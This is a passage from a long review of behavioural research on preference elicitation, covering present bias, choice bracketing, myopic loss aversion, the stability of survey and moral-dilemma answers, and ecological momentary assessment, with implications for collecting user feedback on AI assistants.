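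Even a short delay can be enough to stop people from treating a reward as immediate. In another experiment that Crawford describes, 60% of very thirsty people chose juice immediately over twice as much in five minutes. Only 30% chose juice in 20 minutes over twice as much in 25, although the extra wait was again five minutes. Some of that 30% may not have wanted twice as much juice.

Experiments with money are harder to interpret. People asked how much they would want later instead of $15 today typically say $20 in a month or $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of about 345% and 19% respectively. The much higher rate for the one-month delay is weaker evidence of impatience about the near future than it looks, because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. If they can borrow and save, their choice reflects interest rates more than when they want to enjoy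 things. They may also doubt that the later payment will arrive.

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger avoided these problems in 2015 by using work instead of money. Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the first date came. They put off more work when they chose on the day itself, while a companion study with money found very little inconsistency. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer later pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles in which people divided money or work between dates in a similar way. People were present-biased on average, but estimates varied widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money. There were also modest signs that researchers had over-reported present bias. Typical estimates are much closer to 1 than the 0.5 in the example above is. If the office workers in Amsterdam were typical, either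 many of them were nearly undecided between fruit and chocolate, or food tempts people more than putting off work does.

### Judging one item or a whole set

Someone who faces many choices can consider their consequences together or consider each choice in isolation. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) call these broad and narrow bracketing. They reviewed earlier research and found that people often bracket narrowly even when they could easily bracket broadly, and that broad bracketing generally leaves people better off because it accounts for all the consequences.

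Bracketing can change what a present-biased person chooses. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 6 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm to her health later, and β is again 0.5. Each morning, today's cigarette is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so she smokes it, and she smokes seven over the week. If she decides on Monday for the whole week, Monday's cigarette is still worth 1. For the other six days, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so each cigarette is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. The week's total is 1 − 12 = −11, so she prefers not to smoke at all.

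In that example, the broad decision looks wiser because most of the week lies in the future. But narrow brackets can encourage indulgence even when nothing is immediate. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, describe an experiment in which people imagined a week-long conference and planned on which days to order a rich bread pudding. Those who planned the whole week ordered 2.3 puddings on average, while those who saw the same seven days divided into weekdays and a weekend ordered 4. Present bias can't explain the difference, because every pudding was in the future. People may allow themselves a certain number of treats per period and pay little attention to how long the period is.

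Narrow bracketing seems to be very common. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2023) gave people sets of linked decisions about investing, dividing money between others, and shopping. On a strict test, 40% to 43% of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing, and at most 15% with broad bracketing. When the researchers classified each person by the description that fitted best, 74% were narrow bracketers and 13% broad. Presenting several questions together therefore doesn't ensure that people will consider them together.

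In an interview with Simon Fraser University (2024), Freeman called narrow bracketing a "systematic mistake." That description fits investments, because the gains and losses from different choices add up in the same account. But experiments on variety suggest that people who choose one item at a time sometimes understand their own tastes better.

Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, compared buying several items at once with choosing each item just before consuming it. In one experiment, participants received snacks on three different days. Some chose all three snacks in advance (simultaneous choice), and others chose one on each day (sequential choice). In the first group, 64% chose three different snacks, compared with 9% in the second. A researcher measuring how much these people liked variety would get opposite answers from the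 two methods.

Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with students whose classes met once a week. Students who chose all their snacks at once picked 2.27 kinds on average, compared with 1.61 for those who chose one at a time. Tasting every snack beforehand didn't reduce the variety picked by students choosing all at once, as it should have if they picked a variety because they weren't sure what they liked. Reminding students choosing one at a time what they had eaten the week before didn't increase the variety they picked, as it should have if they wanted variety but had forgotten their last choice.

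When the later snacks arrived, the experimenters asked the students who had chosen all their snacks at once whether they would have preferred something else. Of the 84 with complete answers, 37 wanted to change at least one snack, and 31 of those 37 would have ended up with less variety. This is strong evidence that they had overestimated how much variety they would want, because with six snacks to choose from, random changes of mind would more often have increased the variety. The students also had little reason to admit a mistake, since they couldn't swap snacks.

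People may make this mistake because they imagine the occasions as closer together than they are. A second identical chocolate bar is unappealing right after the first but fine a week later. Among simultaneous choosers who picked two snacks of one kind and one of another, about 65% put the odd one in the middle, as if they needed a break between the matching pair, compared with 28% of comparable sequential choosers. *Is variety the spice of life* describes a wider pattern in which people predict that they will want more variety than they choose in the moment, whether of snacks, pop songs or art.

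Read and Loewenstein also found that grouping choices affects what people pick even when there's almost no delay between them. On Halloween, they offered trick-or-treaters a choice of two similar kinds of chocolate bar at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who took two bars at one house picked one of each kind, compared with 12 of the 25 who took one bar at each house. The houses were less than a minute apart and no child had time to eat anything in between, so neither appetite nor present bias explains the gap. The difference is too large to dismiss easily, although the groups were small and children were assigned by the direction they were walking rather than at random.

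A product that asks about items one at a time might therefore learn more accurately how much repetition a person enjoys, but also learn too much about their immediate temptations. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) studied both effects at once. Participants chose from 24 films, including demanding ones such as *Schindler's List* and lighter ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. According to Crawford, 66% chose a light film for that night, 37% for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that.

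The largest drop comes between tonight and next week, as quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts, because a second week of delay adds no further factor of β. But people who choose several films together also tend to mix them, so some may have added a serious film for variety. The researchers found more virtuous choices and more mixing when people chose simultaneously, both with films and in a second experiment with lottery tickets. They did not determine which method comes closer to what people really want.

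Seeing a longer series of choices does not always strengthen self-control. In some experiments, people gave in more readily when they saw the current choice as one of many similar ones, perhaps because they could plan to behave better next time.

Film rental records suggest that the gap between plans and choices also exists outside the laboratory, though it can be small. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) analysed 101,545 rentals from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post company. Customers listed films they wanted to receive later, kept up to three at home, and chose when to watch each one. A separate group of 145 volunteers rated films by how much people feel they should watch them and how much they want to. Customers kept the "should" films longer. When the first of two films was more of a "should" film than the second, the chance that a customer returned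 them in reverse order rose by 1.3%, from a base of 12%.

The delay before watching serious films shrank as the same customers gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that customers were learning about their own bias, rather than just saving serious films for the right evening. If they are right, repeating the same kind of choice can reduce present bias, at least when people notice an unwatched film sitting at home for weeks.

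### Checking results often

Other research examines how often people review the results of an investment. Loss aversion means that a loss affects people more than an equal gain. Investments that rise over the long run still fall on many individual days, so a loss-averse person who checks every day sees more losses than one who checks every year. Economists call the combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion."

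In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky and colleagues tested how the frequency of feedback affects investment choices. Participants learned about the investments from experience. Those who received feedback most often took the least risk and earned the least money, although they had the most information.

In the same year, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced a simpler design that many later researchers have copied. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) describes a version with nine rounds, in each of which participants receive some money and bet as much of it as they like. A bet has a one-third chance of gaining 250% and a two-thirds chance of losing the whole bet. One group decides and sees the result every round, while the other decides once for every three rounds and sees the three results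 together. The second group usually bets more.

A worked example shows why they might. Suppose someone bets $100 in each round, and a loss feels one and a half times as bad as an equal gain feels good. For a single round, the average felt value is a third of 250 minus two-thirds of 150, or about −17, so the bet looks unattractive. Three rounds taken together look different:

| Wins in three rounds | Chance | Total result | How it feels |
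|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 in 27 | −$300 | −450 |
| One | 12 in 27 | +$50 | 50 |
| Two | 6 in 27 | +$400 | 400 |
| Three | 1 in 27 | +$750 | 750 |

The chance of seeing a loss falls from 67% to 30%, because one win more than covers two losses. The average felt value rises to about +6, so the same person now accepts. This result depends on how loss-averse the person is. If losses weighed twice as much as equal gains, the person would refuse both versions, though the three-round bet would still seem less bad.

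This design cannot isolate the effect of question frequency, because the second group both sees results less often and makes fewer decisions, each binding for three rounds. Later experiments varied these separately but produced conflicting results about which matters more. In 2005, Charles Bellemare and colleagues found that less frequent information alone made people invest more. In 2008, Thomas Langer and Martin Weber found that the length of the commitment had a larger effect.

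Changing how outcomes are displayed can have a similar effect without any change in frequency. *Risk Aversion or Myopia*, which Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler published in 1999, reports that many people who turned down a series of bets accepted it when they saw the possible totals and their chances. Workers also put more of their retirement savings into stocks after seeing long-term returns rather than one-year returns. This suggests that people's answers depend on the span of time they have in mind, which frequent questions may often shorten and a chart can lengthen again.

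John Beshears and colleagues cast doubt on the original effect in 2017. They paid participants more than $200,000 in total and used more realistic investments, with smaller gains and losses, compounding returns and longer horizons. They found little sign of myopic loss aversion and concluded that the original result depended on bets in which people could lose everything. But they changed several features at once. Compounding, for example, might encourage people to think about the long run, but it also makes each decision matter more, because losses leave less money to invest later.

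Schwaiger and colleagues then varied these features separately, in preregistered online experiments with students in the Netherlands and Austria. They recruited far more participants than most earlier studies because a realistic bet should produce a smaller effect. By their calculation, changing the original gain of 250% and loss of 100% to 25% and 10% shrinks the difference between the one-round and three-round values to about a seventh, which a small experiment could easily miss. The students took less risk when they made decisions and received feedback frequently, in every condition, including the realistic ones. The finding also held across more than 10,000 ways of analysing the data. This makes the null result from 2017 less persuasive, though it doesn't settle how much frequent checking costs investors in ordinary life.

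Low effort by participants may also hide the effect. According to Schwaiger and colleagues, an earlier replication with online workers succeeded only among the more attentive participants. Careless answers add noise, which can make a real difference between two groups hard to detect. Finding no effect of frequency among people who tap through questions quickly therefore wouldn't show that frequent questions are harmless.

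The investors judge each result alone and dislike the losses they see, which can make them too cautious. This differs from present bias, which would lead them to value money more because they will get it today. If users rated an AI assistant after every step of a long task, they might similarly mark it down for a temporary setback in a plan that would work out well. Present bias, by contrast, could lead them to favour a reckless plan just because it starts pleasantly.

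### Asking often without asking about now

Frequency and immediacy usually go together in products, but they are easy to separate on paper. Return to the smoker with β at 0.5. This table gives the value she puts on a cigarette, depending on how often someone asks her and which day the question concerns:

| | About a cigarette today | About a cigarette on a day next month |
|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
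| Asked every morning | 1 each time | −2 each time |

In this model, present bias depends on the delay before the consequences, not on the number of questions, so asking every morning changes nothing within either column. Daily questions about next month would produce far-sighted answers, while a single question at the moment of temptation would produce a present-biased one.

The experiments mostly fit this distinction. The office workers in Amsterdam were asked only twice, and they changed their minds when a snack became immediate. The children on Halloween responded to how the choices were grouped, although the timing was almost the same. In the investment studies, people who answered more often also received more feedback or made shorter commitments. There is good evidence that frequent asking produces present-biased answers when each question concerns the present moment, and some evidence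 that judging items one at a time can make this worse. A direct test of frequency would randomly assign some people to be asked every day and others once a month, all about the same future event.

A thumb icon after a chatbot's reply combines all the risky features, since it appears often and users rate only one reply, based on how they feel at that moment. An assistant could instead ask each evening how the user would like it to handle disagreements next month, which would be just as frequent but much less exposed to present bias. How much people's immediate ratings of AI advice differ from their later ones is a separate empirical question, as is whether feeds that learn from quick choices end up serving people's impulses.

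Questions about the future can change what people later do. In another part of Read and Loewenstein's snack experiment, students chose their first snack and then predicted their next two. They expected to choose an average of 1.90 different kinds across the three snacks and then chose 1.94, while students who made no prediction chose 1.61. Nobody reminded them of what they had written or held them to it, but the predictions seem to have served as a plan. An assistant that asked every evening about next month might get more far-sighted answers partly because its questions changed the preferences it was trying to measure.

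## Studies that put the same question to the same people again

Researchers measure how stable people's answers are by asking the same people the same question at different times and counting how many answers change. Political scientists began doing this with large groups of voters in the 1950s, and so many answers changed that they have argued about the reasons ever since. The competing explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of asking more often.

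### Answers from people who have no opinion

Over four years in the late 1950s, interviewers repeatedly asked the same American voters the same policy questions. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The political scientist Philip Converse, who published these results in 1964, concluded that many people had no real opinion on the issues and picked an answer almost at random. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he later called these unstable views "non-attitudes."

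People's answers can also change because their views do. If views drift over time, people's third answers should resemble their second more than their first. Converse found that the first answer predicted the third just as well as the second did. He argued that the only plausible explanation was a mixture of people who never change their answer and people who answer at random every time. This explanation fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse suspected that a few people really had changed their minds on those.

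This model makes it easy to work out what more questions would do. Let s be the share of people with a fixed opinion on a question with two sides. Everyone else repeats their earlier answer half the time, so the share of people who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

If 13 people in 20 do so, s is 0.3. Someone who answers at random has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer in three interviews, so another 17.5% of people would then look as firm as the 30% who really are. After ten interviews, only about one person in 700 would still look firm by luck. Frequent questions would therefore identify the people without opinions but would not improve their answers. Averaging those answers would produce a steady score near the middle of the scale, which a designer could easily mistake for a moderate view.

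### People with conflicting opinions

Other political scientists replied that most people do have stable attitudes, but vague survey questions measure them badly. This is close to the earlier measurement model, in which people have a settled valuation and their answers sometimes slip from it. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found both explanations inadequate. They describe a teacher who wanted more government spending in May, because schools were in crisis, but wanted cuts in June, because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. It would be odd to say that this teacher had no opinion, or had a single opinion that the survey measured badly.

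In Zaller and Feldman's theory, most people hold conflicting "considerations," or reasons for favouring one side or the other. A question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to come up. People then answer with the average of whatever came to mind.

They tested this in a 1987 survey by interviewing 457 people, then 360 of them again a month later, and asking what went through their minds. When interviewers told people to stop and think before answering, about 75% voiced some conflict or doubt on each issue. Other respondents explained their thoughts just after answering. If all their remarks in both interviews pointed the same way, they gave the same answer twice 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. If their remarks were evenly divided, they did so only 50% to 59% of the time, although this group was very small. Conflict within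 a single interview barely predicted whether someone would change their answer. The teacher, for example, sounded sure both times. A designer who looks for hesitation in one session will therefore miss many people who later change their answers.

Suppose 80% of the considerations a woman has in mind favour more spending. If she bases each answer on a single consideration, two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she thinks of five considerations and goes with the majority, she will favour more spending 94% of the time, and two answers will agree 89% of the time. On this account, low-effort answers are noisier, but asking again on other days averages out the noise, and the share of her answers favouring more spending approaches 80%. Asking again a minute later helps much less, because she is still thinking of the same considerations.

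Questions asked close together can also influence each other. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73%. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues later found that such effects averaged 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it very important, and that other people were not affected. A frequent prompt could therefore sway people as well as record their passing moods, especially if it always appears beside the same content.

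### Answers that are good enough

The social psychologist Jon Krosnick attributes poor answers to low effort. A careful respondent works out what a question means, searches their memory, combines what they find into a judgment and matches it to one of the options. People who satisfice give an acceptable answer with less thought than the question needs. They either take all of these steps carelessly (weak satisficing) or skip the memory search and the judgment and choose whatever looks reasonable (strong satisficing). Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is hard and when people have less practice thinking about the topic or little motivation.

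Frequency matters here mainly because it affects motivation. Some people start a questionnaire intending to answer well, then get tired or distracted as the questions continue. A hundred careful comparisons in an afternoon could therefore make their answers much worse, while one tap a day should have little effect.

Satisficers reading a list of options often take the first one that seems reasonable. Krosnick notes that whenever a study of written lists had found an order effect, it favoured the early options. These effects were generally stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills and, in a 1927 experiment, when people were tired. But Krosnick was surprised that people who were less certain of their opinions did not show larger order effects, which suggests that weak opinions and satisficing may be less closely connected than they seem.

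Satisficing can also make answers look more reliable than they are. Someone who always picks the middle of the scale or the option on the left will score perfectly on a test of stability. To detect this, a researcher has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and see whether the person picks the same option or the same position.

Asking more questions can sometimes reduce satisficing. In one experiment that Krosnick describes, people tended to choose the last option they heard, but not when they had first answered other questions on the same topic, presumably because those questions brought relevant knowledge to mind. A few related questions might therefore improve answers before a longer series wears people out.

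### Whether practice brings out steadier preferences

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals in 1979, proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He argued that people have coherent underlying preferences that they discover through practice. Unfamiliar tasks bring out biases, but with enough experience and incentive people make considered choices. If he is right, answers should become steadier and less biased with repetition, as long as people experience the consequences of their choices.

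In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) recalls testing the hypothesis with colleagues around the turn of the century. People made the same kinds of risky choice repeatedly for real money, sometimes in markets, and often kept violating the standard theory of consistent choice. Like the noise auctions, these results suggest that repetition alone doesn't reliably remove bias, although repetition with harsh penalties did eliminate preference reversals.

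Kahneman objected to Plott's view that rational choices need no explanation and that psychology accounts only for the errors. He compared this to studying only optical illusions and treating accurate vision as self-explanatory. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear weather.

In emails that Sugden reproduces, Kahneman nevertheless argued that people can often tell which of their conflicting answers represents them better. In one problem, people are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they imagine having lost one than if they imagine having lost the same amount in cash. Kahneman had informally asked people both questions in a row. Those who started with the lost ticket often switched from refusing to buy a ticket to buying one, while those who started with the lost cash kept to their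 original choice. People seemed to trust the cash version more. With the disease problem about lives saved and lives lost, however, people who saw that they had contradicted themselves were "dumbfounded" and couldn't say which answer represented them better.

If Kahneman was right about the tickets, repeating a question helps people most when the wording changes, because only then can they notice that their answers conflict and resolve the conflict. They can't do this when a prompt uses identical words every day. Sugden doubts that people's sense of their "true self" is consistent enough to resolve many such conflicts, and Kahneman's observations were too informal to settle the disagreement.

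### Ten sessions of choosing who gets a kidney

Much of this evidence comes from opinion surveys and gambles, but *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined the kind of judgment that researchers collect to build people's moral values into AI systems. Participants from the online platform Prolific chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped from left to right and their features in a different order, to make the pairs harder to recognise.

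The researchers ran two versions. Study One described each patient by four features, including past crimes and alcohol use. Study Two used five, including the years of life a transplant would add and the time already spent waiting. It also showed every repeated pair twice per session and made people confirm each choice. Both versions included three pairs that should have been easy and three that should have divided people. Only one of those last three divided people in Study One, so Study Two is more informative.

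Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person chose whichever patient they chose more often. If someone chose Patient A in 16 out of 20 showings, their stability was 80%. The measure can't fall below 50%, and a person who tossed a coin 20 times would average about 59%. In Study Two, average stability was at least 99% for each easy pair. The contested pairs gave these results:

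| Contested pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability | Mean time when people made their usual choice | Mean time when they departed from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Two | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Three | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

With a stability of 86%, two answers picked at random from the same person would disagree roughly a fifth of the time, which is more than the 14% that the figure might suggest, because either answer could be the unusual one. Asking each person only once would not reveal this disagreement.

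If people either held a fixed preference or answered at random, as Converse proposed, their stability scores would cluster at 100% and around 59%. On each contested pair, 15 to 23 people never changed their answer, and only three or four had a stability below 60%. Another 20 to 25 people scored between 80% and 99%. Someone answering at random would score in that range only about once in a hundred times with 20 answers, or once in nine with ten. Most of these people must have leaned towards one patient and sometimes chosen the other, which Zaller and Feldman's theory explains much better than random answering does.

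Haste doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because on all three pairs people took longer to answer when they departed from their usual choice. Leaving out answers that took less than nine seconds also didn't raise average stability across the six repeated pairs, which went from 93.1% to 92.1%.

The closeness of the choice explains more. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added the weights into a priority score for each patient. On the contested pairs, people answered more consistently when their estimated scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The amount of information to compare probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, since one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features.

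Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person can give different answers to the same question without changing their view. If two patients' scores differ by 1.8, the person chooses the higher-scoring patient 86% of the time in every session, and if they differ by 4.6, 99% of the time. Close decisions also tend to take longer, so closeness could explain why the unstable answers were slow. One weakness is that the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated pairs whose stability they wanted to explain. A later study by an overlapping team left the repeated pairs out of the estimate and still found that answers were less stable when the scores were close.

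These results don't show that answering quickly is harmless, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to answer faster. Participants also had good records on Prolific, and the researchers discarded any session in which someone failed an attention check, such as by giving the kidney to a patient who would lose ten years of life. The results therefore describe fairly conscientious people working at their own pace, and most people aren't that careful when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon.

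Boerstler and colleagues also compared each participant's overall patterns of choice across sessions. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and used the models to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, predictions from the same person's different sessions matched 79.6% of the time on average. Even a perfectly consistent person would score below 100%, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a person's rule exactly. To allow for this, the researchers invented a fixed rule, such as always favouring the patient who has waited longer and using other features only to break ties. They applied it to the same questions and trained models on the resulting answers. The predictions of these models matched 88.6% of the time.

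They take the nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next. The gap could also arise if people's priorities stayed constant but they wavered on close calls, because the fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same question. The models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, so people appear only slightly more consistent with themselves than with others. But the comparison is uneven, because the models of different people used data from all of each person's sessions, which is much more data. With equal amounts of data, the difference would probably be larger.

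The samples were small, and many people dropped out. In Study One, 19 of the 30 people recruited answered enough questions for the analysis. In Study Two, 52 of 82 did, and only 29 finished all ten sessions. If those who stayed were more patient or more interested than those who left, the true instability is higher. The participants were mostly in the United States and had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might have given steadier answers.

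People answer close comparisons least consistently, but these comparisons also give those training an AI system the most information about where a person draws the line between two options. Repeating a question is therefore worthwhile when the options are close, but mostly wastes the person's time when one is clearly better.

### Learning, boredom and changes of mind

Boerstler and colleagues pooled their sessions when they reported stability, so their figures don't show whether people became steadier with practice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, allows a better look at change over time. It again used 60 kidney choices per session, this time with eight features per patient and up to five sessions about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed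 all five.

People departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained a model on each session, and agreement between models was lower when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Converse's random answerers would disagree with their earlier answers just as much after two days as after ten, so at least some people's answers seem to have changed in a more lasting way than noise would explain.

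Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by the stability of their answers and of their models. Even the 147 people who were steadier than most on both measures relied more and more over time on the feature that mattered most to them. Plott's hypothesis could explain this, since people may have worked out what they cared about and stopped weighing the rest. Fatigue could also produce much the same pattern, because a tired person can save effort by checking one row instead of eight.

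For a developer, people's later answers are the better guide to what they want if they were learning, but the earlier ones are better if they were tired. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. At the end, the researchers asked people who had completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The steadiest groups rated more features as important than their choices suggested they had used. They may have simplified more than they realised, or described their decisions as more thorough than they were. But when people ranked the features instead, the groups did not differ significantly.

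Another 153 people were unsteady on both measures. They kept using many features, and the apparent weights of those features changed from session to session. They also answered faster than a smaller group whose answers wavered but whose overall pattern held. Haste may have contributed for some of them, although slower people were slightly less stable across the study as a whole. An AI model trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest group. In three of four tests, its errors also increased with the number of questions since training.

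Explaining an answer can change it too. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while talking it through. One first said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant should be irrelevant, then began to treat it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A designer who asks people for reasons so that they answer more carefully may therefore change their preferences as well as reduce the noise in their answers.

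Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" for changes in people's answers caused by taking part in earlier rounds. They usually detect it by asking experienced respondents and newcomers the same questions at the same time. If both groups' answers differ from those given in the first round, something in the world has probably changed, whereas a gap between the groups suggests that the earlier questions affected the answers. The comparison has to allow for drop-out, because the experienced group contains only those who were willing to continue.

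The larger kidney study compared participants with their own earlier answers, so it can't separate the effects of practice from those of the passing of time. A group who answered for the first time on the day of the fifth session would have helped. Randomly varying the number of sessions would have been better still, because it would have shown whether answering five times rather than twice changes what people prefer. Keswani and colleagues also spaced their sessions days apart, and fatigue may build up differently when prompts arrive several times a day.

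### Questions that change what people do

The question-behaviour effect occurs when asking people about something changes what they later do. The students who predicted their snacks and then chose more variety are one example. Voting is another. Krosnick cites research in which pre-election interviews made people more interested in politics and led them to make commitments to vote that became "self-fulfilling prophecies."

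The size of this effect is hard to judge from ordinary surveys. The share of respondents who say they voted is usually higher than the population's actual turnout, and pre-election interviews are only one of the reasons. People who refuse to be interviewed are also less likely to vote, so interviewed people would vote more even if the interview had no influence on them. Some respondents also say they voted when they didn't, and at least some of them seem to be misremembering rather than lying. In one study, warning respondents about such memory mistakes and encouraging them to think carefully significantly reduced the number of false claims.

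A fair test would choose at random whom to interview before an election, then use official records to check who voted, including those who refused the interview. An assistant could be tested similarly by having it ask a random half of its users whether they plan to exercise more, then comparing how much both halves exercise. If it asks everyone, there is no comparison group, and a change caused by the questions will look like a preference users had all along.

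## Studies that prompt people many times a day

The kidney studies left a day or more between sessions, and most repeated surveys leave months or years. Health researchers and psychologists often ask much more frequently, using ecological momentary assessment (EMA), also called experience sampling. A participant's phone beeps several times a day, usually at times they can't predict, and shows a short set of questions. A typical question is "Right now, how stressed do you feel?", with five answers from "not at all" to "extremely." Others may cover where the person is, who they are with and what they are doing.

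EMA is meant to reduce memory errors. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* explains that a conventional questionnaire, such as the Beck Depression Inventory, asks people to recall and summarise two weeks of symptoms. With EMA, people report only current or recent experiences, and the researcher calculates the average. Asking at many different moments also reduces the effect of passing states, such as a bad morning, on that average, as in the earlier measurement model.

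Prompting people many times a day works only if the moments they report on are typical of their day. In *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?*, Schneider, Toledo and colleagues (2025) gave 339 adults motion sensors and prompted them five times a day for a week. People were more likely to delay answering when they were physically active, and they tended to answer once they had slowed down. The delays added a little random error but no detectable bias, probably because the questions asked about the time before the prompt. If late answers describe "right now" instead, the data will miss the busy moments when people put off answering.

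### How researchers count missed and careless answers

Suppose a phone is scheduled to deliver ten prompts in a day but is switched off for five of them, and its owner answers the other five. She has answered 50% of the scheduled prompts (the compliance rate) and 100% of the delivered ones (the completion rate). Researchers don't always make clear which rate they are reporting, and some use "compliance" for both. They usually measure burden by asking people how disruptive or tiring the prompts were.

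Careless answering is harder to measure. To detect it, researchers can include a question with an obvious answer or an instruction to pick a particular option. They can also look for answers that are implausibly fast, identical throughout a questionnaire, or inconsistent across questions about the same thing.

Estimates of careless responding depend a lot on how it is measured. Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, prompted 782 Spanish students four times a day for two weeks. Only 0.86% of completed questionnaires took less than a second per question or had the same answer throughout. But 17.5% of the students counted as possible careless responders, because they answered fewer than 45% of the prompts or gave very inconsistent answers about their mood. The larger figure partly reflects missed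 prompts, which aren't the same as careless answers.

Most of these checks don't work on a question that takes one tap. A single answer can't show whether someone gave the same response to every question or contradicted themselves, and a fast answer doesn't suggest carelessness when the question was designed to be answered quickly. A company that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore has little way to tell which ratings people gave without thinking.

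### More prompts or longer ones

Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2022) tested how prompt frequency and questionnaire length each affect perceived burden and compliance. They randomly assigned 163 students in Belgium to three, six or nine prompts a day for two weeks, with questionnaires of up to 30 or up to 60 questions.

The longer questionnaire raised burden at each prompt by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. It also reduced the attention people said they had paid by 0.24 points, and lowered compliance. For a woman prompted three times a day, the estimated chance of finishing a questionnaire fell from 89% to 84%. Frequency had no clear effect on any of these. Students who received nine short questionnaires a day found each prompt less of a burden than those who received three long ones, even though they had up to 270 questions to answer a day, compared with 180.

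On four of the 14 days, an attention check told students to choose "not at all," and they chose something else in only 19 of 528 cases. With so few failures, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of frequency on carelessness. The only two people who dropped out had both been assigned nine long questionnaires a day, so that combination of frequency and length may be too much for some people.

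*The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) compared three and nine prompts a day among 313 students in Germany and found that the more frequent prompts were more burdensome. The groups swapped schedules after a week, but the main comparison uses only the first week. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Businelle, Hébert and colleagues, 2024), a nationwide American experiment, compared two and four prompts a day over four weeks among 411 adults with an average age of 48. It also varied the questionnaire length, schedule, payment method and response scale.

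| | Prompts per day | Pay | Burden of more prompts | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | 3, 6 or 9 | €40, €60 or €80 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 3 or 9 | equal | 2.56 against 2.01 out of 7 | 68% against 71%, not significant |
| Businelle and colleagues | 2 or 4 | up to $56 or $112 for the prompts | more people said there were too many | 84.5% against 82.4%, not significant |

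Pay could explain why the first two experiments found different effects on burden. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the extra money may have offset the annoyance of extra prompts, and Hasselhorn and colleagues, who paid both groups the same, agree that this is possible. When Eisele and colleagues asked students what payment would be fair, the average answers were about €49, €57 and €71 for three, six and nine prompts a day. Students might have seen frequent prompts as more work, but they already knew they would receive €40, €60 or €80, and those amounts could have anchored their answers.

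Pay can't be the whole explanation, because Businelle and colleagues offered twice as much for twice as many prompts and still received more complaints. The wording of the burden questions may matter too. At each prompt, Eisele and colleagues asked whether "this beep" had disturbed people. Hasselhorn and colleagues asked, among other things, how much the number of signals that day had annoyed people, and Businelle and colleagues asked whether there had been too many. Someone prompted nine times a day could find no single prompt disturbing and still think there were too many. Hasselhorn and colleagues took their questions from a 2003 experiment with chronic pain patients, which also found that more frequent prompts raised burden but didn't change compliance.

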